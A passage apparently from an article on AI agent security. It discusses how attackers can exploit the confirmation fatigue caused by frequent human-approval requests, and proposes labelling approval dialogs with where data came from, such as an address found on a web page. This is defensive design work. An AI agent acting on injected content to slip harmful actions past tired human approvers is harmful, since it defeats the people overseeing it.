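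When a rule blocks something useful, the easiest solution is to ask a person. But Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the *confirmation fatigue* that frequent requests cause. If an agent handles 50 tasks a day and a fifth need approval, as the AgentDojo classification might suggest, its manager will get 10 requests a day. That seems manageable, but ten such agents would generate 100.

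Labels could at least make those requests more useful. A dialog that reads "send this email?" gives the manager very little information. Since the software tracks where the recipient's address came from, the dialog could instead show that the address is not on the supplier list and that the agent found it on a web page. A busy manager would then be more likely to notice that something was wrong.
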